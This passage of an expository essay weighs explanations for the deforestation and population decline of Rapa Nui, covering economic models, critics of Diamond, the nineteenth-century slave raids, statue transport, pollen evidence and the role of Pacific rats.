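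Merico's review describes a 2006 model in which David Good and Rafael Reuveny gave the islanders complete property rights and the best possible management over an infinite future. The model still produced a boom and bust much like Brander and Taylor's. A likely reason is that a forest that grows by at most 4 per cent a decade is a poor investment for anyone who values food today even slightly more than food later. If a planner who sees everything and can command everyone would also have run the forest down, a collapse proves neither a failure to coordinate nor a failure to perceive the decline.

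This is hard to reconcile fully with Coats and Dalton, although a damped cycle still rises and falls. At the least, the benefit of institutions in these models depends on how the modeller specifies them and on how much the islanders care about the future.

### A slow demise

Brandt and Merico (2015), in *The slow demise of Easter Island*, started the clock in 1200. Their model has separate equations for people, rats and palms, lets cleared land produce food, and adds European diseases from 1722. By changing only the values of the parameters, they made it reproduce three different histories:

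- In the "ecocide" version, the population climbs to 14,600 in the late 1600s and then crashes to below 2,000.
- In the "genocide" version, about 4,000 people live sustainably, with a quarter of the palms still standing, until European diseases arrive.
- In the "slow demise", the population peaks at 6,670 in the fourteenth century, most of the forest has gone by 1550, and numbers drift down to about 3,000 by 1722.

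Brandt and Merico compared the rate of clearing in each version with radiocarbon dates from charcoal, which they treat as a rough record of burning. The slow demise fitted best because it has an early burst of clearing followed by a long decline. But they say they cannot rule out any of the three, and modest changes to the parameters can delay a crash by decades or remove it.

In this model, people clear less forest as palms become scarce. In the slow demise scenario, each person's clearing falls to half its maximum rate when 800,000 palms remain, a tenth of the original number. In the ecocide scenario, this doesn't happen until 250,000 are left, about 3 per cent. Brandt and Merico interpret this threshold as a measure of how ruthlessly the society exploits the forest. If so, people noticed the shortage and responded, but much too late. However, the curve would look the same if people wanted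 to fell just as many palms but had to walk further to find them, so it cannot show that they held back.

All three versions also assume that a bare island feeds fewer people than a fully forested one. The difference is largest in the ecocide version but still considerable in the slow demise, where the forest supports a maximum of about 7,900 people and farmland 1,450. The long decline in population follows largely from that assumption, which DiNapoli, Lipo and Hunt dispute.

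### The reply that the islanders cooperated

Hardin thought a shared resource needed a government to impose limits. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases from around the world in which users had managed without one, and identified eight principles that successful groups had in common. These include clear boundaries, a fair relation between what members contribute and what they receive, collective decisions, mutual monitoring, and penalties that start small. Ostrom also found many groups that failed, and Brander and Taylor cite her work to argue that reform on Rapa Nui was unlikely.

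Other Polynesians did avoid overusing their resources. *Resource Use, Institutions, and Sustainability* (Erickson and Gowdy 2000) contrasts Rapa Nui's overshoot with Tikopia, a tiny island in the Solomons. Diamond also treats Tikopia as a success in *Collapse*, describing how its people limited their population. But Rapa Nui is over thirty times larger and had several rival clans, so its people may have found it harder to agree on limits.

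*Triumph of the Commons* makes the opposite case for Rapa Nui itself, and develops a theme that Lipo and Hunt had already taken up with Pamela Mischen in *Good governance of the commons of Rapa Nui* (2020). DiNapoli, Lipo and Hunt argue that small kin groups shared land, water, fishing places and stone for more than 500 years, and they look for Ostrom's principles in the remains:

- Houses, ovens and gardens cluster around separate ceremonial platforms, which suggests communities with clear boundaries.
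- Injuries on skeletons show that people fought but seldom killed one another. The three archaeologists cautiously compare this with graduated punishment.
- Groups hauled statues across their neighbours' land in full view, so everyone could see who had contributed. A statue might also have advertised a group's strength and made fighting unnecessary.
- Stone from a few quarries turns up all over the island, and no walls kept anyone out.

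On this reading, the statues helped solve the commons problem that Diamond thinks they made worse. The paper has no separate discussion of fair shares or collective decisions, two of the eight principles.

This is reasonable evidence that the Rapanui could cooperate, but most of it concerns resources that are hard to exhaust. Stone does not run out within a few centuries, and groundwater keeps seeping out at the shore however many people drink it. Saving a forest is much harder than sharing a quarry, because groups have to go without something they want instead of just letting one another in.

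The evidence about land is also ambiguous. The naturalist Johann Reinhold Forster, who came with Captain Cook in 1774, wrote that a young man could simply occupy a plot and clear it, and that his relatives would give him cuttings to plant. DiNapoli, Lipo and Hunt quote this as an example of cooperation, but it is also a fair description of open access, the condition that leads to overuse in Brander and Taylor's model.

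The three archaeologists accept that the islanders' use of the forest was in a sense unsustainable, but they mainly argue that the gardens that replaced the palms were worth more. In the palm example, this would reduce the shared loss from 30 baskets to less than 10, so clearing would leave everyone better off. They add that the Rapanui would surely have managed the palms if the trees had been essential, as other Polynesians managed useful trees. This argument is weaker than the evidence on diet and soils because it assumes the cooperation it is meant to support. People caught in a commons problem would have lost essential trees too.

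### What would separate the two explanations

Writers who explain the collapse as a coordination failure often assume that the islanders knew about the damage. *Why Easter Island collapsed*, a London School of Economics working paper, asks in its abstract why they went on "even after they were aware" of it. Whether they were aware is the point in dispute. The table lists some observations and how well each explanation would account for them.

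| Observation | Nobody noticed | People noticed but could not agree |
|---|---|---|
| The palms disappear and the population falls | Fits | Fits |
| The loss takes many generations | Fits | Fits |
| Most of the forest goes within one lifetime | Hard to explain | Fits |
| People turn to smaller trees and other fuels | Fits | Fits |
| Nobody protects any palms | Fits | Fits |
| Some groups protect palms, then the protection breaks down | Hard to explain | Fits well |
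| Palms last longer where one clan controls the land | No reason to expect it | Fits well |

The evidence that writers cite most often, a bare island and a smaller population, therefore cannot show whether the islanders noticed the decline. Slow forest loss does not help much either. Diamond's view requires it, but the islanders in Brander and Taylor's model also take centuries to run down a forest they can plainly see.

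Comparing clan territories would be more useful. People caught in a commons problem have a reason to treat their own palms differently from shared ones, while people who do not notice a decline have none. The comparison would have to account for rainfall, soil and rats, which could also make palms last longer in some places, and it would need a reliable map of which clan controlled which land several centuries ago.

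The pace of felling towards the end is harder to interpret. Clans that see a shared forest running out may rush to take the last palms before their rivals do, so a late surge in clearing would suggest that the islanders saw the decline. The charcoal dates that Brandt and Merico use show an early peak instead. But the islanders could have seen the decline without a late surge, because there may have been too few palms left.

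The two failures can also occur together. Brander and Taylor, drawing on Ostrom, say that the most important aid to reform is a shared and correct understanding of the problem. If some clans blamed the loss of palms on felling and others blamed drought or angry spirits, they could all have seen the decline and still had no basis for an agreement. Evidence that some islanders tried and failed to protect the palms would then not prove that everyone understood the cause.

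Evidence that food per person did not fall as the palms disappeared would count against both this view and creeping normality, because the islanders would have had no harmful trend to notice or stop.

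## The view that outsiders, not the islanders, caused the collapse

In both explanations so far, the Rapanui did themselves serious harm before 1722. Other writers deny this. They think the islanders lost their palms but lived tolerably well without them until foreign ships brought slavery and disease.

### Peiser, Hunt and Lipo, and *Questioning Collapse*

Peiser (2005), in *From Genocide to Ecocide*, accuses Diamond of turning the victims of an extermination into "the perpetrators of their own demise". He argues that Diamond had no sound evidence of famine, civil war or a fall in population before 1722, and that historians had long known who destroyed the society in the nineteenth century. Some early visitors' accounts support him. Roggeveen thought careful farming could make the island an "earthly paradise". Rollin, who came with La Pérouse in 1786, had expected people "exhausted by famine"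 but found a considerable population with more food than it needed.

In *The Statues That Walked* (2011), Hunt and Lipo reached a similar conclusion from fieldwork. According to a summary by the environmental writer Mark Lynas, reproduced in Curry's *The Myth(?) of Easter Island's Ecocide* (2011), the two archaeologists had only meant to add detail to the conventional story. They came to believe that rats did much of the damage to the palms, that the islanders found ingenious ways to farm poor, windy ground, and that building statues helped keep their society peaceful.

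*Questioning Collapse* (2009), a collection edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, challenges Diamond on Norse Greenland and the Maya as well as Easter Island. Kloor's *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable* quotes the book's conclusion that there is no evidence of an ecocide on Rapa Nui in which "a large population crashed from environmental ruin before Europeans arrived". A 2010 post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, also titled *Questioning Collapse*, summarises the book's more general objection that societies have no sharp boundaries, are not uniform, and do not make decisions the way a person does.

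One problem with the creeping normality explanation is that it treats rival clans, over many generations, as a single mind that failed to notice the loss of the forest. Some Rapanui may have noticed while others did not. The coordination explanation avoids this problem because it starts from separate clans with separate interests.

McAnany, Yoffee and their contributors prefer to speak of resilience, since populations change but mostly endure. Diamond replied, in a review of their book for *Nature*, that it made no sense to call "heart-warmingly resilient a society in which everyone ends up dead". The review did not tell readers that the book was a critique of his own work, and the book's editors protested. His reply fits the Greenland Norse better than the Rapanui or the Maya, who still exist. Their survival does not refute Diamond, though, because collapse as he defines it does not require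 extinction.

### What outsiders did to Rapa Nui

The shootings of 1722 began a long series of violent encounters. Peiser reports that about 53 European vessels called at the island between then and 1862, and that other visits probably went unrecorded. In 1805 the crew of the *Nancy*, a schooner from New London in Connecticut, fought the islanders and carried off 12 men and 10 women. Three more violent clashes followed between 1815 and 1825. By the 1830s whalers were reporting that sexually transmitted diseases were a constant problem on the island.

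In October 1862 raiders on two ships seized 150 people and took them to Peru, where they were sold for an average of $300 each. Between December and the following March, raiders took another 1,000 to 1,400. Peiser gives the usual estimate that almost nine in ten of the captives died within weeks or months, but adds that nobody can be certain. After international protests Peru sent about a hundred people back. Most died of smallpox at sea, and the fifteen who reached Rapa Nui brought the disease ashore.

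The anthropologist Alfred Métraux, who worked on the island in the 1930s, wrote that the survivors afterwards had too many bodies to bury and threw them into clefts in the rock. He described people fighting over fields whose owners had died, and then starving. He put the remaining population at about 600. Most of the priests were dead, and nobody has since been able to read the island's script.

Missionaries settled in 1864 and had converted the survivors by 1868. In the 1870s two traders, Jean-Baptiste Dutrou-Bornier and John Brander, set out to remove everyone to Tahiti. Dutrou-Bornier burned people's huts and had their sweet potatoes pulled up three times to persuade them to go. By 1877 only about 110 people were left. Marshall gives almost the same figure for 1868, but that date is probably too early, because the removals to Tahiti had not yet happened.

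Chile annexed the island in 1888, and it became a sheep ranch. The ranch's managers and the Chilean authorities confined the Rapanui to the village of Hanga Roa for much of the following century. One visitor described a barbed-wire fence with gates that closed at six in the evening, and said that little had changed by 1964. The sheep destroyed most of the remaining small trees and caused severe erosion, so the hills are bare today because of ranching as well as early farming.

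If 3,000 people lived on Rapa Nui before the raids, the slavers took between 38 and 52 per cent of them in about six months, and by 1877 the population had fallen by 96 per cent. These percentages are rough. Peiser admits the starting population could have been 5,000 or more, and some of the missing had gone to Tahiti rather than died. Still, the fall is far better documented than anything claimed for the seventeenth century. Kloor points out that in the 2003 lecture Diamond said "an epidemic of cannibalism" had left 90 per cent of the islanders dead. Diamond gave no head count to support this, whereas ships' logs, missionaries and a census record a decline of about that size two centuries later.

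### When the statues fell

Diamond writes that military leaders overthrew the chiefs and priests around 1680, and that rival clans then began to pull down one another's statues. Visitors' reports suggest that most of the toppling came later:

| Year | Visitor | What the visitors reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1722 | Roggeveen | Statues upright; people lit fires and bowed their heads before them |
| 1774 | Cook | Some statues down |
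| 1786 | La Pérouse | Many platforms intact, but people ignored the statues |
| 1838 | Du Petit-Thouars | The last report of statues upright on a platform |
| 1868 | Palmer | Statues "thrown down in all directions" |

None of the early visitors stayed long or saw the whole island, so a few statues may have fallen before 1722. A general campaign of destruction around 1680 is harder to believe.

In *Respect versus contempt for evidence*, their 2007 reply to Hunt and Lipo, Diamond's allies Flenley, Butler and Bahn accept that many platforms stood until the end of the eighteenth century or later, but doubt that anyone still worshipped there. They compare the statues with churches in the Soviet Union, which mostly survived although few people used them. They may well be right about 1786, but that was 64 years after the first landing, and the people Roggeveen saw bowing their heads had evidently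 not lost interest. Clans also seem to have kept building. Scientific American reports that DiNapoli and his colleagues modelled radiocarbon dates from 11 platform sites and found that construction continued after 1722, though not every specialist agrees.

Peiser traces the 1680 date to the Norwegian explorer Thor Heyerdahl, who believed that light-skinned settlers had carved the statues before Polynesians exterminated them. Legend told of a great battle at a ditch on the Poike peninsula. In 1955 Heyerdahl's expedition found charcoal in the ditch and dated it to 1676, give or take 100 years. The legend placed the battle soon after the first settlement, but the expedition moved it to 1680 and treated it as the start of a "decadent" era. Later excavators found root moulds and a tree hole containing charcoal from the eleventh century, but no sign of a battle. Even if the original date is accepted,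 there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the wood burned after 1722.

This is the strongest part of Peiser's paper. He is less consistent about oral tradition, which is Diamond's other main evidence for a civil war. He dismisses the stories as late inventions because Europeans collected them from a few converts after most of the people who knew the old traditions had died. Yet he relies on the same people's recollections when they place the fighting in the nineteenth century, even though his objection, if correct, makes those recollections weak evidence too.

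### Obsidian points

The Rapanui made large numbers of stemmed obsidian blades called *mata'a*, which Diamond treats as spear points and a sign of growing warfare. In 2016 Lipo, Hunt and two colleagues published a study in *Antiquity* that compared the outlines of more than 400 of them. The shapes varied widely, and most were poorly suited to stabbing. The researchers concluded that the blades were general-purpose tools for cutting and for working with plants. Earlier microscopic studies of wear on the edges had also suggested plant cutting, but Flenley and his colleagues object that these studies examined only a handful of *mata'a*.

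The same reply cites Forster, who visited the island with Cook in 1774 and saw islanders carrying spears tipped with "a sharp triangular piece of black glassy lava". A blade badly designed for stabbing could still be used as a spear tip. Flenley, Butler and Bahn call the *mata'a* the Swiss Army knives of Rapa Nui, and they are probably right that fighting was one of several uses.

However, Bahn and Flenley need to show that the blades multiplied before 1722, and Forster came 52 years later. Peiser quotes their own 1992 book, which says that the blades "proliferated in the 18th and 19th centuries". In 2007 they cited the priest and ethnographer Sebastian Englert for the view that the increase began shortly before the first Europeans came. If the 1992 statement is right, many of the blades date from the period of slave raids and shootings.

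Both sides also cite the skeletons that the anthropologist Douglas Owsley and colleagues examined, which show many injuries but few fatal ones. Flenley and his co-authors correctly observe that obsidian can cut flesh fatally without touching bone, but wounds that leave no trace cannot count as evidence of a war.

### Cannibalism

In *Collapse*, Diamond claims that human bones, cracked open for their marrow, became common in late rubbish heaps. His 1995 essay quotes a Rapanui taunt: "The flesh of your mother sticks between my teeth." Peiser finds no accusation of cannibalism before 1845, when a French newspaper told of a ship's officer who escaped from the islanders with tooth marks all over his body. Although Bahn sides with Diamond in the larger dispute, he calls this story "one of the most ridiculous yarns ever spun about the island".

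Missionaries later repeated the charge of cannibalism, but in 1914 the islanders told the archaeologist Katherine Routledge that neither they nor their fathers had ever eaten people. Neither account is very reliable, since converts had reason to blacken their pagan past and their descendants had reason to defend it. Flenley, Butler and Bahn say that archaeologists still lack reliable criteria for recognising cannibalism from human remains, so the bones don't settle the question either. Even the people whose books Diamond used therefore give him little support on this point.

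Peiser then overstates the case against cannibalism. Borrowing a phrase from Flenley and Bahn, he says there is hardly any tangible evidence of customary cannibalism "anywhere, in any period". Archaeologists who have studied butchered human bones in Europe and the American Southwest would disagree. He needed only to say that nobody has shown customary cannibalism on Rapa Nui.

### Did moving the statues use up the timber?

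Diamond believes the islanders dragged their statues on wooden frames or rails. If they moved the statues upright instead, they needed rope and people but few logs. According to island tradition, the *moai* walked, and in the 1980s this inspired a Czech engineer, Pavel Pavel, to rock a statue along on its base.

Lipo and Hunt repeated the test in 2012 with a 4.35-tonne concrete replica. Teams on either side took turns pulling ropes, which rocked the statue from one edge of its base to the other and swung it forward a little each time. A rope behind stopped it from falling on its face. Eighteen people moved it 100 metres in 40 minutes. According to ScienceAlert's *Rapa Nui's famous moai statues really may have walked into place*, starting the rocking is the hard part, and the statue then moves with little effort.

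Lipo and Hunt (2025), in *The Walking Moai Hypothesis*, added a survey of 962 statues and a computer model of the motion. They focused on 62 statues that lie along the old roads. These have wide, D-shaped bases and lean forwards. This shape would help a statue to rock but make it unstable on a platform, so carvers presumably reshaped the base on arrival. The roads are about 4.5 metres wide and slightly hollow, which might have kept a swaying statue on course. Just over half of the road statues lie within 2 kilometres of the quarry, and their number falls with distance. Lipo and Hunt argue that accidents during transport would produce this pattern, whereas people setting statues up for ceremonies would have no reason to place them this way.

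Galaxus' *Were the moai weighing tonnes swung into place* also reports their estimate that 40 people could use the method to move a 20-tonne statue 10 kilometres in 15 to 22 days. That is 600 to 880 person-days of work. If 500 statues of this size travelled that far over 400 years, transport would have taken about 1,100 person-days a year even at the higher figure, equivalent to three people working every day. This would hardly have strained a population of 3,000. However, the estimate assumes that each person could move 500 kilograms of statue, compared with about 240 in the trial, and it leaves out carving, rope-making and raising the statue at the end.

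Jo Anne Van Tilburg, who directs the Easter Island Statue Project at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls the 2012 trial "a stunt and not an experiment" in Scientific American's *Easter Island Statues Might Have Been "Walked" Out of Quarry* and says that the replica had the wrong shape. Lipo and Hunt say that their replica closely follows the shape of the road statues, unlike those in earlier trials. In Live Science's *Easter Island statues may have 'walked' thanks to 'pendulum dynamics'*, the archaeologist Sue Hamilton says that the 2025 work shows upright transport was technically possible, but "it does not prove that it happened".

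The statues' shapes and breakage make it more plausible that they were walked than a successful trial alone would. But a method that works for 4 tonnes on level ground may not have worked for every large statue on every slope. Peiser adds that islanders who wanted rollers and levers could have cut them from the toromiro, a smaller tree that survived on the island into the twentieth century. Whether they walked the statues or used toromiro wood, the islanders could have moved them without destroying the palms and continued after the palms were gone.

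### The reply that trouble came first

Diamond, Flenley and Bahn can accept everything in the colonial record, because a massacre in 1722 or a slave raid in 1862 is not evidence of whether people went hungry in 1650. Diamond describes the raids and the smallpox in *Collapse*, so Peiser is wrong to say that he ignored them.

Flenley and colleagues list ten kinds of evidence that the society was in trouble before Europeans arrived. Seven concern natural resources:

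- Several native land birds became extinct.
- Twenty-four species of nesting seabird disappeared from the island.
- People collected smaller and smaller shellfish.
- Dolphin bones vanish from the later layers at Anakena beach.
- The shrinking forest left too little timber for canoes.
- An analysis of 33,000 pieces of charcoal from hearths suggests that people largely switched from wood to grass for fuel from about 1640.
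- Farmers made rock gardens, which suggests that they needed to get more out of the land.

The other three pieces of evidence are the damaged bones, the obsidian points and the legends of war, famine and ruined platforms between 1650 and 1680. Flenley, Butler and Bahn say that each of the ten pieces alone would only be suggestive, but that together they form "a massive body of evidence".

The list is stronger evidence of environmental damage than of a social collapse before 1722. It makes a good case that the island lost much of its wildlife and nearly all its firewood. People who have to cook over burning grass have probably run out of better fuel. But none of the ten items is a population count, and several have a less gloomy interpretation. Rock gardens may show that farmers solved a problem, and birds can die out while the human population grows. The three items about violence are also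 the least reliably dated.

In 2011 Diamond responded to Hunt and Lipo on Lynas's website. RealKM's *Collapse of the Easter Island ecocide theory* quotes his claim that "essentially all other archaeologists with active programs on Easter Island" considered their conclusions plainly wrong. Hunt and Lipo replied that he had a "vested interest" in his own story. Neither remark is evidence of what happened on the island in the seventeenth century, and the balance of opinion has since moved towards Hunt and Lipo.

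### Where the critics go too far

Peiser describes the island's seafood as "virtually unlimited" because more than 100 species of fish live around it. The number of species does not show how many fish people could catch, particularly without large canoes. He discounts Cook's and La Pérouse's accounts because they stayed for only a few days. Yet he calls Rollin's favourable report "compelling", though Rollin was on the same brief visit as La Pérouse. RealKM notes that Peiser is a prominent climate sceptic who directed the Global Warming Policy Foundation, and suggests that this led people to reject his paper. Peiser had as much of an agenda as he says Diamond did, though that does not make him wrong about the Poike ditch.

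The claim about early epidemics is also weak. Lynas writes that visiting ships brought diseases which killed most of the population, and that slavers later took most of the survivors. Smallpox after the raids is well documented, but a catastrophe of that size before 1862 is not. The population just before the raids is commonly estimated at about 3,000, which is in line with the first visitors' estimates. In 1774 Cook's party thought that fewer than 700 people were left, but Rollin found a "considerable population" only 12 years later. Births could not have made up the difference that quickly, so Cook had probably missed many people who were hiding or living inland. Disease may still have killed many islanders between visits, and numbers may then have recovered, but that is a guess.

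The critics are also inclined to clear the islanders of all blame. According to the publisher's summary that RealKM quotes, *The Statues That Walked* shows that the islanders "did not devastate the palm forest". But Flenley and his colleagues point out that even the rats arrived with the Polynesian settlers. They add that blaming all the damage on Europeans and rats insults the Polynesians by portraying them as passive.

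A catastrophe in the 1860s could have followed either kind of earlier failure. It could also have struck islanders who had lost their forest but coped well enough without it. The table compares what the three views predict.

| | Nobody noticed | People noticed but could not agree | Outsiders caused the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of palm loss | Slow compared with a human lifetime | Slow or fast, perhaps with a rush for the last palms | Slow or fast, provided that food did not run short |
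| Population before 1722 | Rises, then falls well below its peak | Rises, then falls well below its peak | No large fall; the crash comes after contact, above all from 1862 |
| Adaptation | People switch to substitutes bit by bit, without seeing the larger trend | Families and clans adapt on their own land, but joint limits fail | New farming methods keep food per person roughly steady |
| Signs of awareness | No rules or protected groves while the forest is still large | Attempts to protect palms, or quarrels over them | None needed; people may have cleared the palms knowingly because gardens were worth more |

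## How fast the palms of Rapa Nui disappeared, and why

Of the three explanations, only creeping normality requires the forest to have disappeared slowly. Estimates of how long the loss took across the whole island range from 370 to 600 years, but in one place the palms disappeared in about 80. These figures differ partly because the pace of loss varied and partly because the end of a forest is hard to date.

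### Pollen in the craters

Three of the island's craters hold a lake or a swamp: Rano Raraku beside the statue quarry, Rano Kao at the south-western tip, and Rano Aroi high on the slopes of Terevaka. Flenley counted pollen in cores, which are columns of mud drilled from these craters. Radiocarbon dates for some layers allow researchers to convert depth into years. A change from palm pollen to grass pollen shows that the forest was shrinking.

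In Flenley's early cores from Raraku, the change from palms to grass looked almost instantaneous. Rull, in *The deforestation of Easter Island*, attributes this to a gap of several thousand years in the sediment. The gap ended only about 500 years ago, so layers full of palm pollen lay almost directly beneath layers full of grass.

The dates were also unreliable. Hunt (2007), in *Rethinking Easter Island's ecological catastrophe*, points out that Flenley had a single radiocarbon date for more than a metre of mud at Raraku. Flenley had five dates from Rano Kao and concluded from them that clearing had begun by 800, was largely complete by 1200 and ended by 1500. But in 2004 he and two colleagues reported that old and young carbon had settled together in these lakes. Hunt thinks such dates could be several hundred years too early.

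Rull and his colleagues have since studied more complete cores, with these results:

| Crater | When the palms declined | Fall in palm pollen | Regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rano Raraku | From about 450 BCE to 1550 CE, faster from about 1200 and again from about 1450 | 9 per cent a century over the last thousand years | None |
| Rano Kao | From about 1050 to 1600, in three bursts | 9 per cent a century on average, 30 to 50 per cent during bursts | Between the bursts |
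| Rano Aroi | From about 1520 to 1600 | Over 70 per cent a century | Forest spread from about 1400 until just after 1500 |

If this is right, the island lost its forest piecemeal, and the palms at Aroi were at their thickest when those at Raraku had almost gone. But Rull has only one good core from each crater. The Raraku core also lacks sediment from about 500 to 1200, so some of the loss that seems to begin in 1200 may have happened earlier.

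The share of palm pollen also does not translate directly into the share of forest. Scientific American's *Climate, Overpopulation & Environment* explains that the conversion requires a calibration factor for the species, and botanists are unsure which palm species grew on Rapa Nui. Lima and colleagues nevertheless use the Raraku pollen to measure palm cover for the whole island.

### Burnt trunks and old nuts

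Radiocarbon dates on charred palm wood and nutshells avoid the problem of mixed mud. On the Poike peninsula, Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork found no burnt palm trunks from before about 1280. They think fire destroyed the forest there over perhaps 200 years. Daniel Mann and colleagues examined soils at 19 places around the island and dated the erosion that followed clearing to about 1200–1650. *The Human Transformation of Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Pacific Ocean)* (Hunt and Lipo, 2013) concludes from this and similar evidence that the forest disappeared between about 1250 and 1650.

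The end date is the less certain of the two. Members of Roggeveen's expedition in 1722 mentioned small coconut palms, houses covered with palm leaves and, in the distance, "whole tracts of woodland". In 1868 Palmer saw the decaying trunks of what he took for coco palms. Hunt argues that these must have been the native palm, because coconuts came later. In Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island's deforestation, study reveals*, Lipo says more cautiously that the early visitors may have used the word "palm" for some other tree. A few surviving palms would in any case make little difference to the date when most of the forest disappeared.

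Rull calls the loss slow because Rapa Nui would have been bare in about a day if it had lost as much forest each day as the whole world did between 2000 and 2010. This comparison has little bearing on what the islanders noticed, since they saw only their own forest. If the loss was spread evenly over 370 to 600 years, between 0.17 and 0.27 per cent of the original forest disappeared each year.

### How many palms there were

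When a palm dies, its roots can leave hollow casts in the soil. Mieth and Bork measured the density of these casts and of charred trunks at the best-preserved sites, and extrapolated to the rest of the island. They estimated that a dense forest of almost 20 million palms once covered about 80 per cent of the land. Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025) gives 15 million, while Brandt and Merico's model starts with 8 million.

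Twenty million palms on that area would mean about 1,500 per hectare, or one every 2.6 metres, which is very crowded for a large palm. Casts from trees of different generations can lie in the same soil, and counting them as one forest would give too high a number. The best-preserved sites may also have been unusually wooded. Rull and colleagues have suggested that the pollen would fit a patchwork too, with palms only around lakes, marshes and other places with fresh water. So 20 million looks more like an upper limit than a best guess.

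The total number of palms matters for Diamond's last-palm argument, in which people clear only a few trees at a time. To lose 20 million palms in 400 years, the island had to lose an average of 50,000 more each year than grew back, or nearly 140 a day. With a total of 8 million, the average net loss was about 55 a day. Even that is a lot for a few thousand people, though fire would have cleared many of the palms. With either total, the island lost an average of only a quarter of one per cent of the original forest each year.

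### The rat hypothesis

The Pacific rat arrived with the settlers and had no predators on the island. It climbs well and eats palm nuts. A 1984 paper that Flenley co-wrote first suggested that rats had kept the palms from regenerating, and Hunt later based a rival account of the deforestation on this idea. In a 2006 article, excerpted in Far Outliers' *Rapacious Rats Deforested Rapa Nui?* (2006), he reported that virtually all the palm nutshells from caves and excavations had gnaw marks.

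His best support comes from Hawaii. On the dry 'Ewa Plain of O'ahu, J. Stephen Athens and colleagues found that the native palms crashed soon after 1200, perhaps within decades, as the rat population exploded. Charcoal from local fires appears in the mud only after the palms had nearly gone. On the small Hawaiian island of Nihoa, which probably never had rats, palms still grow in dense stands although people farmed and burned much of the land. Nihoa is an imperfect comparison because its inhabitants left before Europeans came, so the palms have had time to recover.

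Hunt and Lipo add that rats like to eat nearly all the plants that died out on Rapa Nui. Rats may also help explain why the toromiro survived into modern times. They damage the seed cases of related plants in New Zealand, but this seems to help the seeds germinate.

Estimates of the number of rats have grown. Kure Atoll, at a similar latitude north of the equator, has about 110 rats per hectare on average and 185 at most, which would give Rapa Nui between 1.9 and 3.1 million. Hunt and Lipo (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*, calculate that the population could have reached 11.2 million within 47 years. This total must depend mainly on how many rats the forest could feed, because in 2013 they wrote that rats can double their numbers every 47 days, and at that rate a single pair would have that many descendants in under three years. The total works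 out at nearly 700 rats per hectare, almost four times the highest density on Kure. Palm nuts are rich food, so this is possible, but the lower estimates are based on actual counts of rats.

The more important claim is that rats ate 95 per cent of the seeds, enough to prevent regrowth. Suppose that a palm with open ground around it would leave R offspring that live long enough to bear fruit. If rats eat a share p of the nuts, the number falls to

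R × (1 − p)

and the palms cannot replace themselves once this is below 1. When rats eat 95 per cent of the nuts, R has to be at least 20. When they eat 10 per cent, an R of 1.1 is nearly enough. A long-lived palm might well manage the second but not the first, so the dispute turns on whether rats ate almost all the nuts or only some of them.

### Objections to the rats

Mieth and Bork replied to Hunt in 2010 that rats had long been able to reach the nuts in caves, and that nuts buried where they fell would be a fairer sample. Only 10 per cent of the buried nuts they found in charcoal layers had gnaw marks. According to Fräßdorf's *Osterinsel (Rapa Nui)*, Hunt and Lipo respond that the marks often cover only a small part of the shell and are easily lost when it breaks. Both objections are reasonable, so no one can tell from the surviving shells what share of the seeds rats ate.

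The evidence of regrowth is harder for Hunt and Lipo to answer. Mieth and Bork found root casts of a second generation of palms above a layer of burnt wood from between 1280 and 1390. At Aroi, palm pollen increased for a century from about 1400, when rats had been on the island for some 200 years. Even if the palms took 70 years to mature, those that first flowered there in the 1400s must have sprouted after the rats came. Rats must therefore have left enough seeds for palms to regrow in some places, at least for a time.

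Mieth and Bork's allies also point to Chile, where more than 80,000 wine palms grow in La Campana National Park among rodents that eat their seeds. Hunt and Lipo object that foxes, wildcats and birds of prey limit the number of rodents there. They are probably right that the Chilean palms are weak evidence for what happened on an island without such predators.

Hunt and Lipo's argument from rat bones is weaker. They report that rat remains at Anakena beach fell by 93 per cent over time, which they take as evidence that people did not turn to rats as other food ran out. The figure matches the counts from one excavation, for which *Re-evaluating Claims of Subsistence Change and Ecological Collapse on Rapa Nui* (Lipo and Hunt, 2025) lists 300 rats in the earlier layer and 21 in the later one. But fish, birds and sea mammals also fell by nearly 80 per cent between those layers, so fewer bones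 of all kinds ending up in the later sand may explain much of the drop. In another excavation at Anakena, rat bones were about as common in the middle layers as in the deepest. Lipo and Hunt warn in the same draft that the way sand and rubbish built up can produce such swings.

Flenley and his co-authors' other reply, that the settlers brought the rats, concerns blame and leaves open what killed the palms.

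### How rats and people could have done it together

Hunt and Lipo do not claim that rats alone destroyed the palms. As the palms became scarce, the rats would have lost their main food and declined too, which should have let some palms survive. Rats also leave grown trees standing. (Green Matters' *Scientists Found an Unlikely Culprit Driving Catastrophic Deforestation in Chile's Easter Islands* reports that rats devoured almost 95 per cent of the palm trees, but the study's figure is for seeds.) A wine palm can live for up to 500 years, so a forest without seedlings would take centuries to die of old age. At Aroi, the forest disappeared in 80 years amid heavy burning. People, or possibly a drought, must have killed mature palms there.

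An example with invented numbers shows how the two causes could combine. Suppose 0.2 per cent of the palms die of old age each year, people fell another 0.5 per cent, and enough new palms can grow to replace both, so the forest stays the same size. If rats then eat 95 per cent of the seeds, new palms replace only 0.035 per cent a year. The table shows what remains after 400 years, ignoring the decades a seedling takes to grow.

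| | No rats | Rats eat 95 per cent of seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody fells palms | All of the forest | About half |
| People fell 0.5 per cent a year | All of the forest | About 7 per cent |

In this example, no particular share of the loss can be assigned to rats, because the same felling that ruins the forest when rats are present would do no harm without them.

The mix of causes probably varied from place to place. On Rapa Nui, unlike on Hawaii's 'Ewa Plain, fire usually accompanied the loss of palms, which suggests that people caused more of the loss on Rapa Nui than in Hawaii. The evidence for fire is good. The evidence that rats slowed regrowth is decent, but nobody has shown that they stopped it.

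Rat damage fits creeping normality better than felling does, because the islanders would have found it harder to notice. A forest that has stopped replacing itself looks healthy for decades while the old trees are still standing. A farmer might have seen gnawed nuts and few seedlings without concluding that her great-grandchildren would have no forest.

### What each generation would have seen

Suppose that the forest took 400 years to disappear, or 16 generations of 25 years.

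If people removed all the palms over 16 generations, the same number in each, the first generation would lose 6 per cent of the forest. That number would be a growing share of the palms left. Generation k would lose 1/(17 − k) of the palms standing when it was born, which is 11 per cent for the eighth generation, 20 per cent for the twelfth, half for the fifteenth and all of them for the sixteenth.

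People might instead have cleared less as palms became scarce, so that each generation lost the same share, q, of what it had started with. Such a forest never quite reaches zero, so take 1 per cent as the end point:

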